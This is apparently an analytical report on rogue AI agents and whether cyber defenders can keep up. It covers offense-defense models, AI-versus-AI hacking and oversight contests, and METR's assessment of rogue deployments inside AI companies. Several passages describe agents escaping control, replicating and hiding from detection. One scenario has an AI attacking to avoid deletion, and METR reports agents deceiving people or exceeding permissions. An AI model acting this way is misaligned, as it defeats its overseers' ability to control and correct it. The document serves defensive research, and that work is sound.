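Most of these advantages help an intruder with a single, one-time goal. An agent trying to survive has a harder task, and the work of Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, suggests that this changes the balance between attacker and defender.

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, defines the balance between attack and defence by comparing the benefit of attacking, minus its cost, with the benefit of defending, minus its cost. She concludes that attackers appear to have the advantage mainly because their goals are simpler and many defenders manage their systems badly. Both sides need similar skills, and defenders have full access to their own computers, whereas attackers must find a way in. The balance therefore depends on who is fighting and what they are trying to achieve, so it makes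 no sense to ask which side is favoured in cyberspace as a whole.

Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's programme by less than three months. The greatest expense was finding out how the plants worked. Engineers pass much of that knowledge on in person and never write it down, so hackers can't steal it from a computer.

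An AI agent would face the same obstacle if it tried to control a factory or a power station, even if it could write malicious software cheaply. But Stuxnet is a single case, and Slayton warns against complacency. Both sides in that case valued the outcome at far more than they spent, so a determined attacker might accept the cost.

A rogue agent trying to keep running has complicated goals even if it never manufactures anything. It has to find processors and either pay for or steal them. If it rents them, it has to get past identity checks and leave a record of its payments. If it steals them, the owner may notice a slow machine or a large electricity bill. It has to keep doing this for as long as it runs, and each rental or theft gives defenders another chance to notice.

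Copying itself makes an agent harder to remove but easier to discover. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being noticed on a given day. Defenders will then find at least one copy on 63% of days. If they can only remove the copies they find, this hardly matters, because a population that doubles every ten days adds about 70 copies a day. But if all the copies use the same payment method or produce the same pattern of network traffic, one discovery could help defenders find hundreds. An agent could reduce this risk by making its copies behave differently, but that would take extra work and create more chances to make a mistake.

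Defenders can also cooperate openly. Barten and Martin list resources that a lawful AI could use and a rogue one might not have, including legitimate money, public credibility and help from the authorities. A cloud company can ask a bank to freeze an account or ask the police to seize a server. These resources help only when defenders use them. In the July intrusion, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence for a week before they compared it.

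Vitalik Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts. He thinks bug-finding AI will eventually make cybersecurity strongly favour defenders. He expects flaws to persist where people's intentions are hard to specify and in software where nobody prioritises security, but not in systems that keep people alive. His evidence, a decline in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, is weak because it comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled.

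Buterin's wider case against an easy AI takeover depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control them all. The AI must also be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Abram Demski, replying to the essay in a discussion Kokotajlo started, argued that the scenario Buterin was criticising violates these conditions. In that scenario, all the best AIs are on the same side, so people would depend on them for defensive technology, and the AIs could supply poor versions or none.

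Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected in the same discussion that people often don't build defences even when they could. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why nobody had built one beforehand. His example isn't about network security, but the objection applies there too, because even defenders with a good model need somebody to decide that a particular defence is worth building.

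People also disagree about what kind of defence to build. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over any central system built for hunting. Kokotajlo agrees where there is a choice, but points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. Software is easier to protect than people because a fix can be copied with almost no effort. But some machines have no one maintaining them, and an agent that settles on those will stay there until somebody looks for it.

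Kapoor and colleagues take a position close to Buterin's. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence today, to become central to a broad set of defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think aligning models and restricting access will be enough. *AI as Normal Technology* had already proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

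### How the offset changes as both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of two sides independently searching a system with 10 vulnerabilities can also show how far the offset might move as models improve. Suppose that each side has the same probability x of finding any given vulnerability, and that the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defenders missed. The attacker's chance of success is then:

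P = 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰

| Share of vulnerabilities each side finds (x) | Attacker's chance of success | Offset (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | −392 |
| 10% | 61% | +78 |
| 50% | 94% | +490 |
| 90% | 61% | +78 |
| 99% | 9% | −392 |

The two sides are equally capable in every row of the table, so the capability gap is always zero. Yet the attacker's chance of success rises from 9% to 94% as both improve, then falls back to 9%. Equal capability therefore doesn't guarantee constant risk. If defenders were keeping up, a rise in the agent's score could mean more risk in the first half of the table and less in the second.

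It is hard to tell which half of the table describes the world. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2005 argument by Eric Rescorla that attackers are unlikely to discover the same vulnerabilities as defenders, which would put defenders near the top of the table. The most sophisticated study available to them, from 2017, supported his argument but wasn't conclusive. Mozilla's jump in Firefox discoveries with Mythos Preview also supports it, because the jump suggests that earlier searches had missed most of the flaws. If a much stronger model later searched the same code and found almost nothing, that would suggest defenders were approaching the bottom of the table.

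Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this rise and fall:

- Defenders who fully protect a weak point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, defenders can fully protect every weak point.
- At lower levels of investment, attackers can exploit the gaps.
- An attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more of the weak points.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the effect of gaps in a defense with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Germany attacked where the line didn't reach. They think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much, because France could have extended the line.

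The second condition is the most doubtful for rogue agents, because nobody can protect every machine on the internet that might host a copy.

More investment on both sides can also favour attackers indefinitely. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If A missiles face D interceptors, shared equally among them, and each interceptor works with probability k, the expected number of missiles that get through is:

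A(1 − k)^(D/A)

If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target, five out of ten missiles get through on average. If both sides fire a hundred times as many, 500 out of 1,000 get through. The defenders still have one interceptor per missile, but the ship is much worse off. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a navy could ever fire enough interceptors to form a solid wall, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

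Fraudulent messages to a company's staff might follow the same pattern, although Garfinkel and Dafoe leave that case to future research. If a defender's model blocks 99% of these messages, an agent that sends 1,000 gets ten through, and one that sends 100,000 gets 1,000 through, even if the defender buys enough computing power to check every message. The company could reduce the danger by limiting what a deceived employee can do, such as by requiring two people to approve large payments.

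### Harm that defenders can and can't reverse

When an agent spreads by copying itself, defenders get many chances to stop it. If they miss a copy on Monday, they can look again on Tuesday with Monday's evidence. A late response can still work, although there will be more copies to remove.

Some harm leaves no second chance. Nobody can bring back people killed by a biological weapon or make secrets private again once they are public. Defenders then have to stop the agent before it acts, and their chance of doing so depends on how long it needs to prepare. Suppose they take ten days on average to find and stop an agent, with the same chance of success on each day:

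| Time the agent needs before it can act | Chance that defenders stop it first |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 95% |
| 10 days | 63% |
| 1 day | 10% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% |

The defenders are the same in each row. Even if they became ten times faster, they would stop the one-hour attack only 4% of the time. A single offset can't describe the contest between an agent and its defenders, because the same defenders can be very likely to stop the agent's slow plan and very unlikely to stop its quick one.

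Barten and Martin describe two kinds of takeover attempt that correspond roughly to the ends of this table. In the slow version, people come to depend on an AI that is secretly gathering resources for a single decisive attack. In their hypothetical example, such an AI passes its safety tests, then starts hiding copies of itself in other systems. Network monitoring detects the unusual traffic, and people isolate the AI before it can do more. The example shows how later safeguards could make up for an early failure, but because it is invented, it isn't evidence of how often they would.

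In the fast version, which Barten and Martin call a "blitz", an AI attacks during or soon after its development. It might sabotage power and communications or blackmail people for resources. Such an attack would be less well prepared and more likely to fail. But they think an AI might still try it if it expected its developer to delete or replace it, because even a small chance of success would be better than none.

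This weakens Buterin's argument that defences don't have to be perfect, because a high probability that an attack will partly fail should deter an AI from trying. That risk could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, but an agent that expects to be shut down next week has much less to lose.

A weak agent can also bargain by threatening irreversible harm. Christiano imagines a world in which 1% of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half of the world. The other 99% can't copy the strategy, because they don't want to destroy the world. Their greater resources help only if they can prevent the 1% from carrying out the threat.

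Defences that work without detecting an attacker are the most useful against fast attacks. Buterin's main example is airborne disease. He suggests that better ventilation and air filtering could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune defences by one and a half. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles from spreading. These are rough guesses, and an engineered disease could be worse than measles. Even so, filters that are already running don't depend on anyone identifying the attacker or responding within the hour. They must be installed beforehand, though, and Buterin accepts that many of his proposals would be unrealistic to install quickly in today's world.

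## Tests in which AI models both attack and defend

Researchers need contests between equally capable sides to measure the offset, and contests between unequal sides to measure how much a capability gap matters. Several groups have now run both kinds of contest between AI agents, but their results don't yet give a reliable value for either quantity.

### Matches between equal models

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, an online platform for hacking practice. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with the same vulnerabilities and had 15 minutes to protect their own machine and break into the other team's. Each team had two agents running Claude Sonnet 4, one attacking and one defending. The defending agent had root access (full administrative control) to its team's machine, while the attacking agent started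 with only its target's address.

With two teams in each match, there were 46 attacks and 46 defences:

| Result | Cases out of 46 | Rate | Compared with the attackers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% | Significantly higher (p = 0.0193) |
| Defender patched and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | No significant difference (p = 0.81) |
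| Defender patched, kept services available and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% | No significant difference (p = 0.21) |

If the two true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time (p = 0.0193). The defenders' lead disappeared once they had to keep services running, because they often broke something while patching. Some changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login.

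Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter comparisons as near-parity, and as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. But a test this small could easily miss a real advantage. For the comparison that required working services, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers.

The time limit also made the attackers look weaker. Only one gained full control of its target and captured the hidden file that proved it. The agents were not fully autonomous, because people had to step in when the attackers struggled with a common networking tool. Hack The Box closed this part of its platform in June 2025, so Balassone and colleagues could not run more matches.

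### Why these rates don't give the offset

In the contest formula, the attacker succeeds exactly when the defenders fail. Balassone and colleagues' two main rates don't have this relationship, because an agent can patch one hole while an intruder comes in through another. Their match-by-match results make it possible to pair each attack with the defence it faced:

| | Defender patched something | Defender patched nothing |
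|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 8 | 5 |
| Attacker did not get in | 17 | 16 |

In 8 cases both agents counted as successful, and in 16 neither did. Attackers got in more often against defenders that had patched something (32%) than against those that hadn't (24%). The patches probably didn't help the attackers. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, or some machines may have had flaws that both agents could find easily.

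For the same 23 matches, the sign of the offset b can depend on which event counts as a win for the attacker. If initial access counts, the success rate is 28.3% and b = −162, which favours defence. If anything short of a complete defence counts, the rate is 84.8% and b = +298, which favours attack.

The first value also counts every failed attack as a success for the defenders. Some attackers probably failed because the machine was hard to break into or because they ran out of time. Balassone and colleagues had no matches without a defender, so they couldn't measure how much difference the defenders made.

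A test with the same model on both sides also cannot show the effect of a capability gap. The gap is zero in every match, so the results would look the same whether a six-month lead was worth 20 rating points or 400.

### Matches between unequal models

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran similar 20-minute matches between different models on ten machines. They work at Alias Robotics, a security company that develops the model alias1. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches took part in both studies.

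| Model | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| alias1 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |

With ties counted as half a win, GPT-5 scored 60%, equivalent to a lead of about 70 rating points over its average opponent. But every team both attacked and defended, so any advantage to attackers helped both teams equally, and the results can't reveal the offset. They also can't show whether GPT-5 was better at attacking, better at defending, or just less likely to break its own services.

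A second set of matches is more relevant to autonomy evaluations, because it suggests that scores on fixed tasks can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat alias1 on two sets of standard hacking exercises, by 75% to 67% and by 46% to 31%. But it won 20% of its matches and lost 30%, while alias1 won 30% and lost 20%. The evidence is limited, because the matches used only two easy machines and each model ran in different software.

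Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as an attacker and as a guard, which avoided the problem of mixed roles. They ran four games and compared the ratings with the models' general capability scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general capability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
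| Mafia | One player secretly works against five others | Both roles improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposing answers and a third judges | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | One model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it | Both roles improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A model plays an AI trying to escape from its developer | Guards improve, attackers stay roughly level | 9.4% |

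Engels and colleagues calculated the last column by assuming that the AI under oversight was 400 points more capable than the first guard. People could bridge the gap in steps, using each model they had successfully overseen to guard a slightly stronger one, but every step had to succeed. With this gap, the guards had about a one-in-two chance of success in Debate and a one-in-ten chance in Backdoor Code, so the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task.

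In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because they were better at writing programs that worked. Once a model had produced a working backdoor, greater capability didn't make it better at deceiving the guard. A fixed test would therefore measure part of their improvement.

These games are very different from a real intrusion. In Wargames, the players only described their actions, and another model narrated the results and decided whether the AI had escaped.

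METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also supports the idea that relative ability matters. Stronger monitoring models caught more agents secretly doing a second task, and the ratio of the agent's ability to the monitor's helped predict how many agents went uncaught.

### Simulated networks with AI defenders

Researchers have recently started adding AI defenders to cyber ranges, the simulated networks that usually have none. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack four networks. They tested each network first with no defender, then with Opus 4.6 defending it, and finally with alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

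| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 machines | 6 of 6 targets captured | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Larger network, 30 machines | 20 of 30 targets captured | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines taken in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
| Health provider and government agency | 16 machines taken in about 48 h | 0 of 15 in 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 in 4 h 39 min |

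The first two rows show the defenders' best results, which came when they had access to every machine. When a single agent defended one machine, the attacker went around it and still captured 4 of 6 targets on the small network and 18 to 21 of 30 on the larger one.

The zeros in the table overstate the defenders' success. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A company could not do this for long, and it would count as a failure under Balassone and colleagues' stricter rules.

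On the last network, the undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions, and took only three machines in the first four hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped the defended tests after less than seven hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. Alias2-mini deserves little credit for that result, because it put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out.

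The clearest comparison comes from the company network, where the defender, Opus 4.6, changed the passwords of all user accounts but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found the new passwords in records of the defender's commands. The defence still roughly halved the number of machines lost and tripled the time the attack took.

Alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took two hours. But Alias2-mini changed no passwords, and four hours into the attack it locked itself out of its own machine. As in the Hugging Face intrusion, early detection helped little without an effective response.

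These results also show why attack and defence need separate ratings. As an attacker, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 targets across eight test networks, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. Yet both models scored perfectly when defending the two networks in the table's first two rows. Locking down machines they already controlled was probably easy, and the tied scores can't show which model defends better.

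The defenders had large advantages too. They had administrator passwords and a map of the network, and they started 30 minutes early on the two most realistic networks. The attacker was noisy even though it was instructed to be stealthy, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think they probably overestimated how well defenders detect attacks. They also tested each pair of models only once on each of the two most realistic networks.

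Two other projects tested AI defenders against more predictable attacks. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) ran 18 trials of one attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. Their agents contained the attack in 13. In four of the other five, the surrounding software rejected the agent's report because it didn't follow the required format, and in the fifth, the agent decided not to act.

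The newest results come from *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI defender against seven attacks on two networks that include industrial equipment. The defender uses fixed rules to respond immediately to familiar threats and a language model to look for what the rules have missed. In one attack, the warning signs were too ambiguous for the rules. The defender lost all five protected assets when it used the rules alone, but none when it also used the language model. In another, an intruder kept returning with a stolen credential. The rules ended each session but didn't prevent the next one, while the language model went on to restrict the credential.

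The software around the model was essential. When Boboila and colleagues gave models the raw security logs, even the best one processed them at only about a quarter of the speed at which they arrived. Only 3.8% of its detections were correct, and running it for a year would have cost about $37 million. Their system therefore condenses the logs before passing them to the model. Without such software, an organisation could have the same model as a rogue agent and still defend itself badly.

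The AI attackers in Boboila and colleagues' tests try another route when one fails. But they don't study the defender and change their strategy in response, or attack the defending AI itself, both of which a capable rogue agent might do.

### A grid of attackers and defenders

Researchers could measure both the gap effect and the offset by having several models attack and defend in every combination. Suppose they test an old, a middle and a new model, and record how often each attacker succeeds. These figures are invented:

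| Attacker | Old model defends | Middle model defends | New model defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 64% | 36% | 15% |
| Middle model | 85% | 64% | 36% |
| New model | 95% | 85% | 64% |

The offset b comes from the diagonal, where each model faces itself. The gap is zero there, so the formula simplifies to b = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)). A success rate P of 64% gives an offset of 100 points in the attacker's favour.

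Changing one side at a time isolates the effect of the gap. Against the old defender, replacing the old attacker with the middle one raises the success rate from 64% to 85%. The odds of success rise from about 1.8 to 5.6, equivalent to 200 rating points. If the two models came out six months apart, attackers would succeed 85% of the time instead of 64% against defenders who get access to new models six months late.

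The first column resembles an ordinary autonomy evaluation because the defender never improves. There, the attackers' success rises from 64% to 95%. But if defenders always have the newest model, the relevant figures are on the diagonal, and they don't change.

A real grid could also disprove this argument. If every attacker did equally well against all three defenders, the defender's model would make no difference and the attacker's score would be enough to predict the outcome. If the diagonal rose from 50% to 64% to 76%, the offset would be growing by 100 points with each model, and the attacker's score would matter even when the two sides were equally capable.

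Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, have run a real grid of this kind, although their attackers tried to manipulate AI assistants instead of breaking into networks. Each figure is the attacker's success rate over 105 contests:

| Attacker | Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
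| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

All three figures on the diagonal favour the defender, but the offsets are quite different: −311 for Opus 4.6, −458 for GPT-5.4 and −211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No single value of b would fit all three models well.

Averaging across tasks also hid large differences between them. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defender on each task, Opus 4.6 revealed a protected secret 30 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times. On a task where attackers falsely claimed authority, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in 26 times and Opus 4.6 never did. Attackers who could choose the task would succeed much more often than they did on average.

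The rules of the contest mattered even more. Attackers had up to 15 attempts, and if only the first had counted, they would have succeeded at most 1% of the time against any defender. In a separate test, attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and in none when they couldn't. When defenders could remember earlier attempts as well, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%. Any measured offset therefore applies only to the rules used in that test.

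For rogue agents, those rules should reflect the agent's goals and what defenders can realistically do. For example, the attacker could win if a working copy of it is still running after a week. The defenders would win if they prevented this while keeping legitimate services available, so they couldn't succeed by disconnecting everything. Boboila and colleagues' scoring system is a starting point, because it tracks the attacker's progress, the damage to important systems and the disruption caused by the defence throughout each test.

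Both sides should start with the same budget for running their models, since extra computing can make up for months of progress. Researchers could then vary each side's budget separately. Defenders should also face realistic delays, such as waiting for a person to approve a shutdown at night. These delays could decide the outcome because intruders move quickly. They take an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to figures that Boboila and colleagues cite.

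The grid also needs a column with no defender, to separate the defenders' contribution from the difficulty of the network. The attacker and defender must run on separate machines. In one early experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the two agents shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions on it, which included administrator passwords.

In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) present a platform that lets any attacking program face any defending one through a common interface. The platform tests attacks on language models, but a similar interface for networks would make it easier to test each attacker against each defender.

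Each cell would need many runs because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a study that repeated the same attack 100 times per agent and found success rates between 25% and 85%, depending on the model. Even with 100 runs, a measured rate of 64% would be consistent with a true rate of 54% to 73%, which corresponds to an offset of roughly 30 to 170 points. Fitting the formula to the whole grid would narrow this range if the formula described the results well.

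A three-by-three grid of attackers and defenders with 100 runs per cell would take 900 contests. At AISI's estimate of $85 for one long attempt with an Opus model, the attackers alone would cost about $77,000. A large developer or a government institute could afford that, but the grid would need regular updates. Adding a fourth model would require seven new cells, or 700 more contests, whereas a fixed test would need only the new model's runs.

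## What single-model evaluations can still establish

Contests between agents and defenders are expensive, so developers and governments will probably keep basing most decisions on tests of one model at a time. They use the scores to argue that a model is harmless, to estimate the capability gap, to warn defenders, and to compare how dangerous different models are. The gap argument hardly affects some of these uses, but it does mean that the scores can't show which of two models is more dangerous.

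### When an agent can't do the work

An agent that can't obtain computing power or start a copy of a model won't survive on its own, even if nobody tries to stop it. Some AI safety researchers defend autonomy evaluations for this reason. They see replication as a fairly low bar, roughly within reach of a decent software engineer, and they don't think an agent that can replicate would necessarily cause a disaster. But an agent that can't replicate is unlikely to do anything worse outside its developer's control.

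The contest formula leaves this out, because it contains only the two ratings and the offset. An agent also has to do the work itself, however weak its defenders are. Suppose every test task is a step the agent can't avoid, and its chance of doing the work (S) is independent of its chance against the defenders (P). Its overall chance is then S × P. These invented figures use a test difficulty of 1200 and no offset:

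| Agent | Defenders | Test score (S) | Chance against defenders (P) | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 1% | 85% | 0.8% |
| 1000 | 700 | 24% | 85% | 20% |
| 1500 | 1200 | 85% | 85% | 72% |
| 2000 | 1700 | 99% | 85% | 84% |

The agent leads its defenders by 300 points in every row. In the first row it is still nearly harmless because it can't do the work, but in the last row it can do almost all of the work, so only the defenders can stop it. The inability argument is sound for weak agents, whoever is defending, but it weakens as the agent's score rises.

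Evaluators also have to show that the agent cannot bypass the step it fails. All seven models failed RepliBench's identity check, but an agent that steals computing power does not have to pass one.

Showing that an agent is unlikely to complete a step takes many failed attempts. If an agent fails all ten attempts at a step, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and even 1% may be too high for an agent that can try hundreds of times.

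The argument is weaker for agents inside an AI company, and some of its supporters agree. The company gives those agents computers, credentials and work to do, so they can skip many of the steps that autonomy evaluations test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already running on OpenAI's hardware and didn't have to steal any weights.

By 2026 the scores had risen too far for the argument to offer much reassurance. Opus 4.6 hacked a server and installed a working model on it in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Wiblin says the best models METR examined could complete almost all of its software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. He thinks it is no longer safe to assume agents are too unreliable to operate on their own, unless companies actively make it hard.

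Anthropic had a similar problem with a different threshold, for models that can automate AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It has since published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that judgement alone.

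Agents in early 2026 were still bad at avoiding detection, so evaluators could argue that a rogue agent would soon get caught. This is also an argument from inability, but it works only if somebody is looking for the agent, so evaluators who rely on it have to say who is looking.

### Measuring the gap and warning defenders

Nobody can calculate the capability gap without measuring the agent. A security team might know that its own model is six months old, but it can't tell how far behind that model is until someone tests the newest one. People who accept the gap argument therefore still need difficult single-model tests.

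Easy tests give poor estimates of an agent's rating. If an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 135 points wide. If it succeeds in 97 of 100, the interval is about 380 points wide, because near 100%, tiny differences in success rate correspond to large differences in rating. An estimate that uncertain is nearly useless, since defenders 380 points behind an agent would lose about 90% of contests that favor neither side.

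A sudden rise in scores is also a useful warning. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If all the exercises were equally hard, the gain is about 370 Elo points in three months. OpenAI began planning as if every new model might reach "High", the second-highest risk level in its safety framework.

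The next warning had more immediate effects, even though OpenAI hadn't measured a capability gap. In August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability. It then applied its strictest security rules to all work with Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new rules.

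In 2024, Anthropic changed the official purpose of its replication tests to providing a warning. Its original policy automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate on its own. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had in mind didn't justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint, so a model that reached it would prompt further tests and faster work on safeguards.

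Warnings are useful only if defenders have time to act on them. Open-weight models take about four to seven months to match the cyber skills of closed ones, so defenders who see a high score for a closed model have roughly that long to prepare for agents running on open weights. If the tested model itself goes rogue, they may have no time to prepare. Most of the agents in the July intrusion ran on a model that nobody outside OpenAI could test.

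Defenders can learn more from a breakdown of a model's results than from its total score. The AI company Reflection tested its own model, Beam, and other open-weight models on 50 hacking challenges for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Most of the models solved nearly all the easy challenges and between half and two-thirds of the medium ones, but each solved only one to six of the 14 hard ones. They also struggled with attacks that required many steps. Defenders facing these models should therefore worry first about routine weaknesses, which agents could exploit in large numbers.

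### Why equal scores don't mean equal danger

The gap argument is a sound objection to using scores to rank models by danger. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 did about equally well in Anthropic's test on part of the Chrome browser. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, few defenders had anything as good, but by the time GLM-5.3 appeared in August, defenders had spent four months fixing software with stronger models.

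That makes GLM-5.3 sound less dangerous, but its weights are public and Z.ai can't take them back. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) found that someone with a model's weights could train it to stop refusing harmful requests without making it less capable. Many more people could therefore turn GLM-5.3 into an attacker. The test scores don't show which of these differences matters more.

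The danger also depends on the victim. A critic of open-weight releases points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. An agent with a given score could therefore be a manageable problem for a cloud company and a disaster for a hospital.

Scores are a better guide for comparing models that would face the same defenders. If two such models come out in the same month, the higher-rated one has the better chance of success, whatever the defenders' rating and the offset. A government institute with time to examine only one of them could reasonably choose the higher-rated one. That choice might still be wrong, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat alias1 on standard hacking exercises but did worse in matches against opponents.

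### Judging agents against a company's response

Evaluators can account for defenders without staging a full contest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also asked how well such a deployment would withstand the company's attempts to find and shut it down.

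Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR organised the evidence under three headings:

- **Means:** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to find out what the agents could do. They could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.
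- **Motive:** METR collected incidents from its own tests, public reports and the companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** METR examined the companies' safeguards. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a rogue model.

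METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states the main conclusions in terms of how the company responds. The first row below also draws on Wiblin's account:

| Company's response | What agents could do in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the person using the agent | Plausibly start a small rogue deployment without that person noticing |
| Active investigation | Could not hide a deployment of significant size |
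| High-priority effort to shut it down | Could not keep the deployment running |

The agents had the technical skill to start a deployment, but keeping it hidden would have required a long series of good decisions with no serious mistakes. A benchmark score could not have distinguished between these cases. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for a rogue agent, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. 80,000 Hours reports Rein's estimate that Anthropic would catch a rogue agent within a few days, or weeks at most, because the agent would have to do a lot to achieve anything.

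These conclusions are judgements, because METR didn't test how long a company would take to remove an actual rogue agent. The companies also had considerable influence over what METR could publish. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could remove confidential information. METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers can't use the report to tell which was best prepared.

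METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026 but doesn't appear to have published one yet.

The July intrusion was an unplanned test of the first round's conclusions. OpenAI staff didn't follow up on the early warning signs, so the agents never faced the kind of investigation METR had in mind. When OpenAI finally made stopping the agents a priority, it shut down every job it knew about within days.

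This broadly fits METR's conclusions, although the agents used newer models than the ones METR had examined. It also shows how much the reassuring part of those conclusions depends on the company, because an agent that can't survive an investigation can still do a lot of damage if nobody starts one.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Developers set thresholds in advance for how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. An absolute threshold describes what the model can do. A relative threshold compares the model with something else, such as the tools attackers already have or the abilities of defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has collected its members' thresholds for cyberattacks, and they differ in this respect:

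| Company | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help | Nothing |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws | Other public research and tools |
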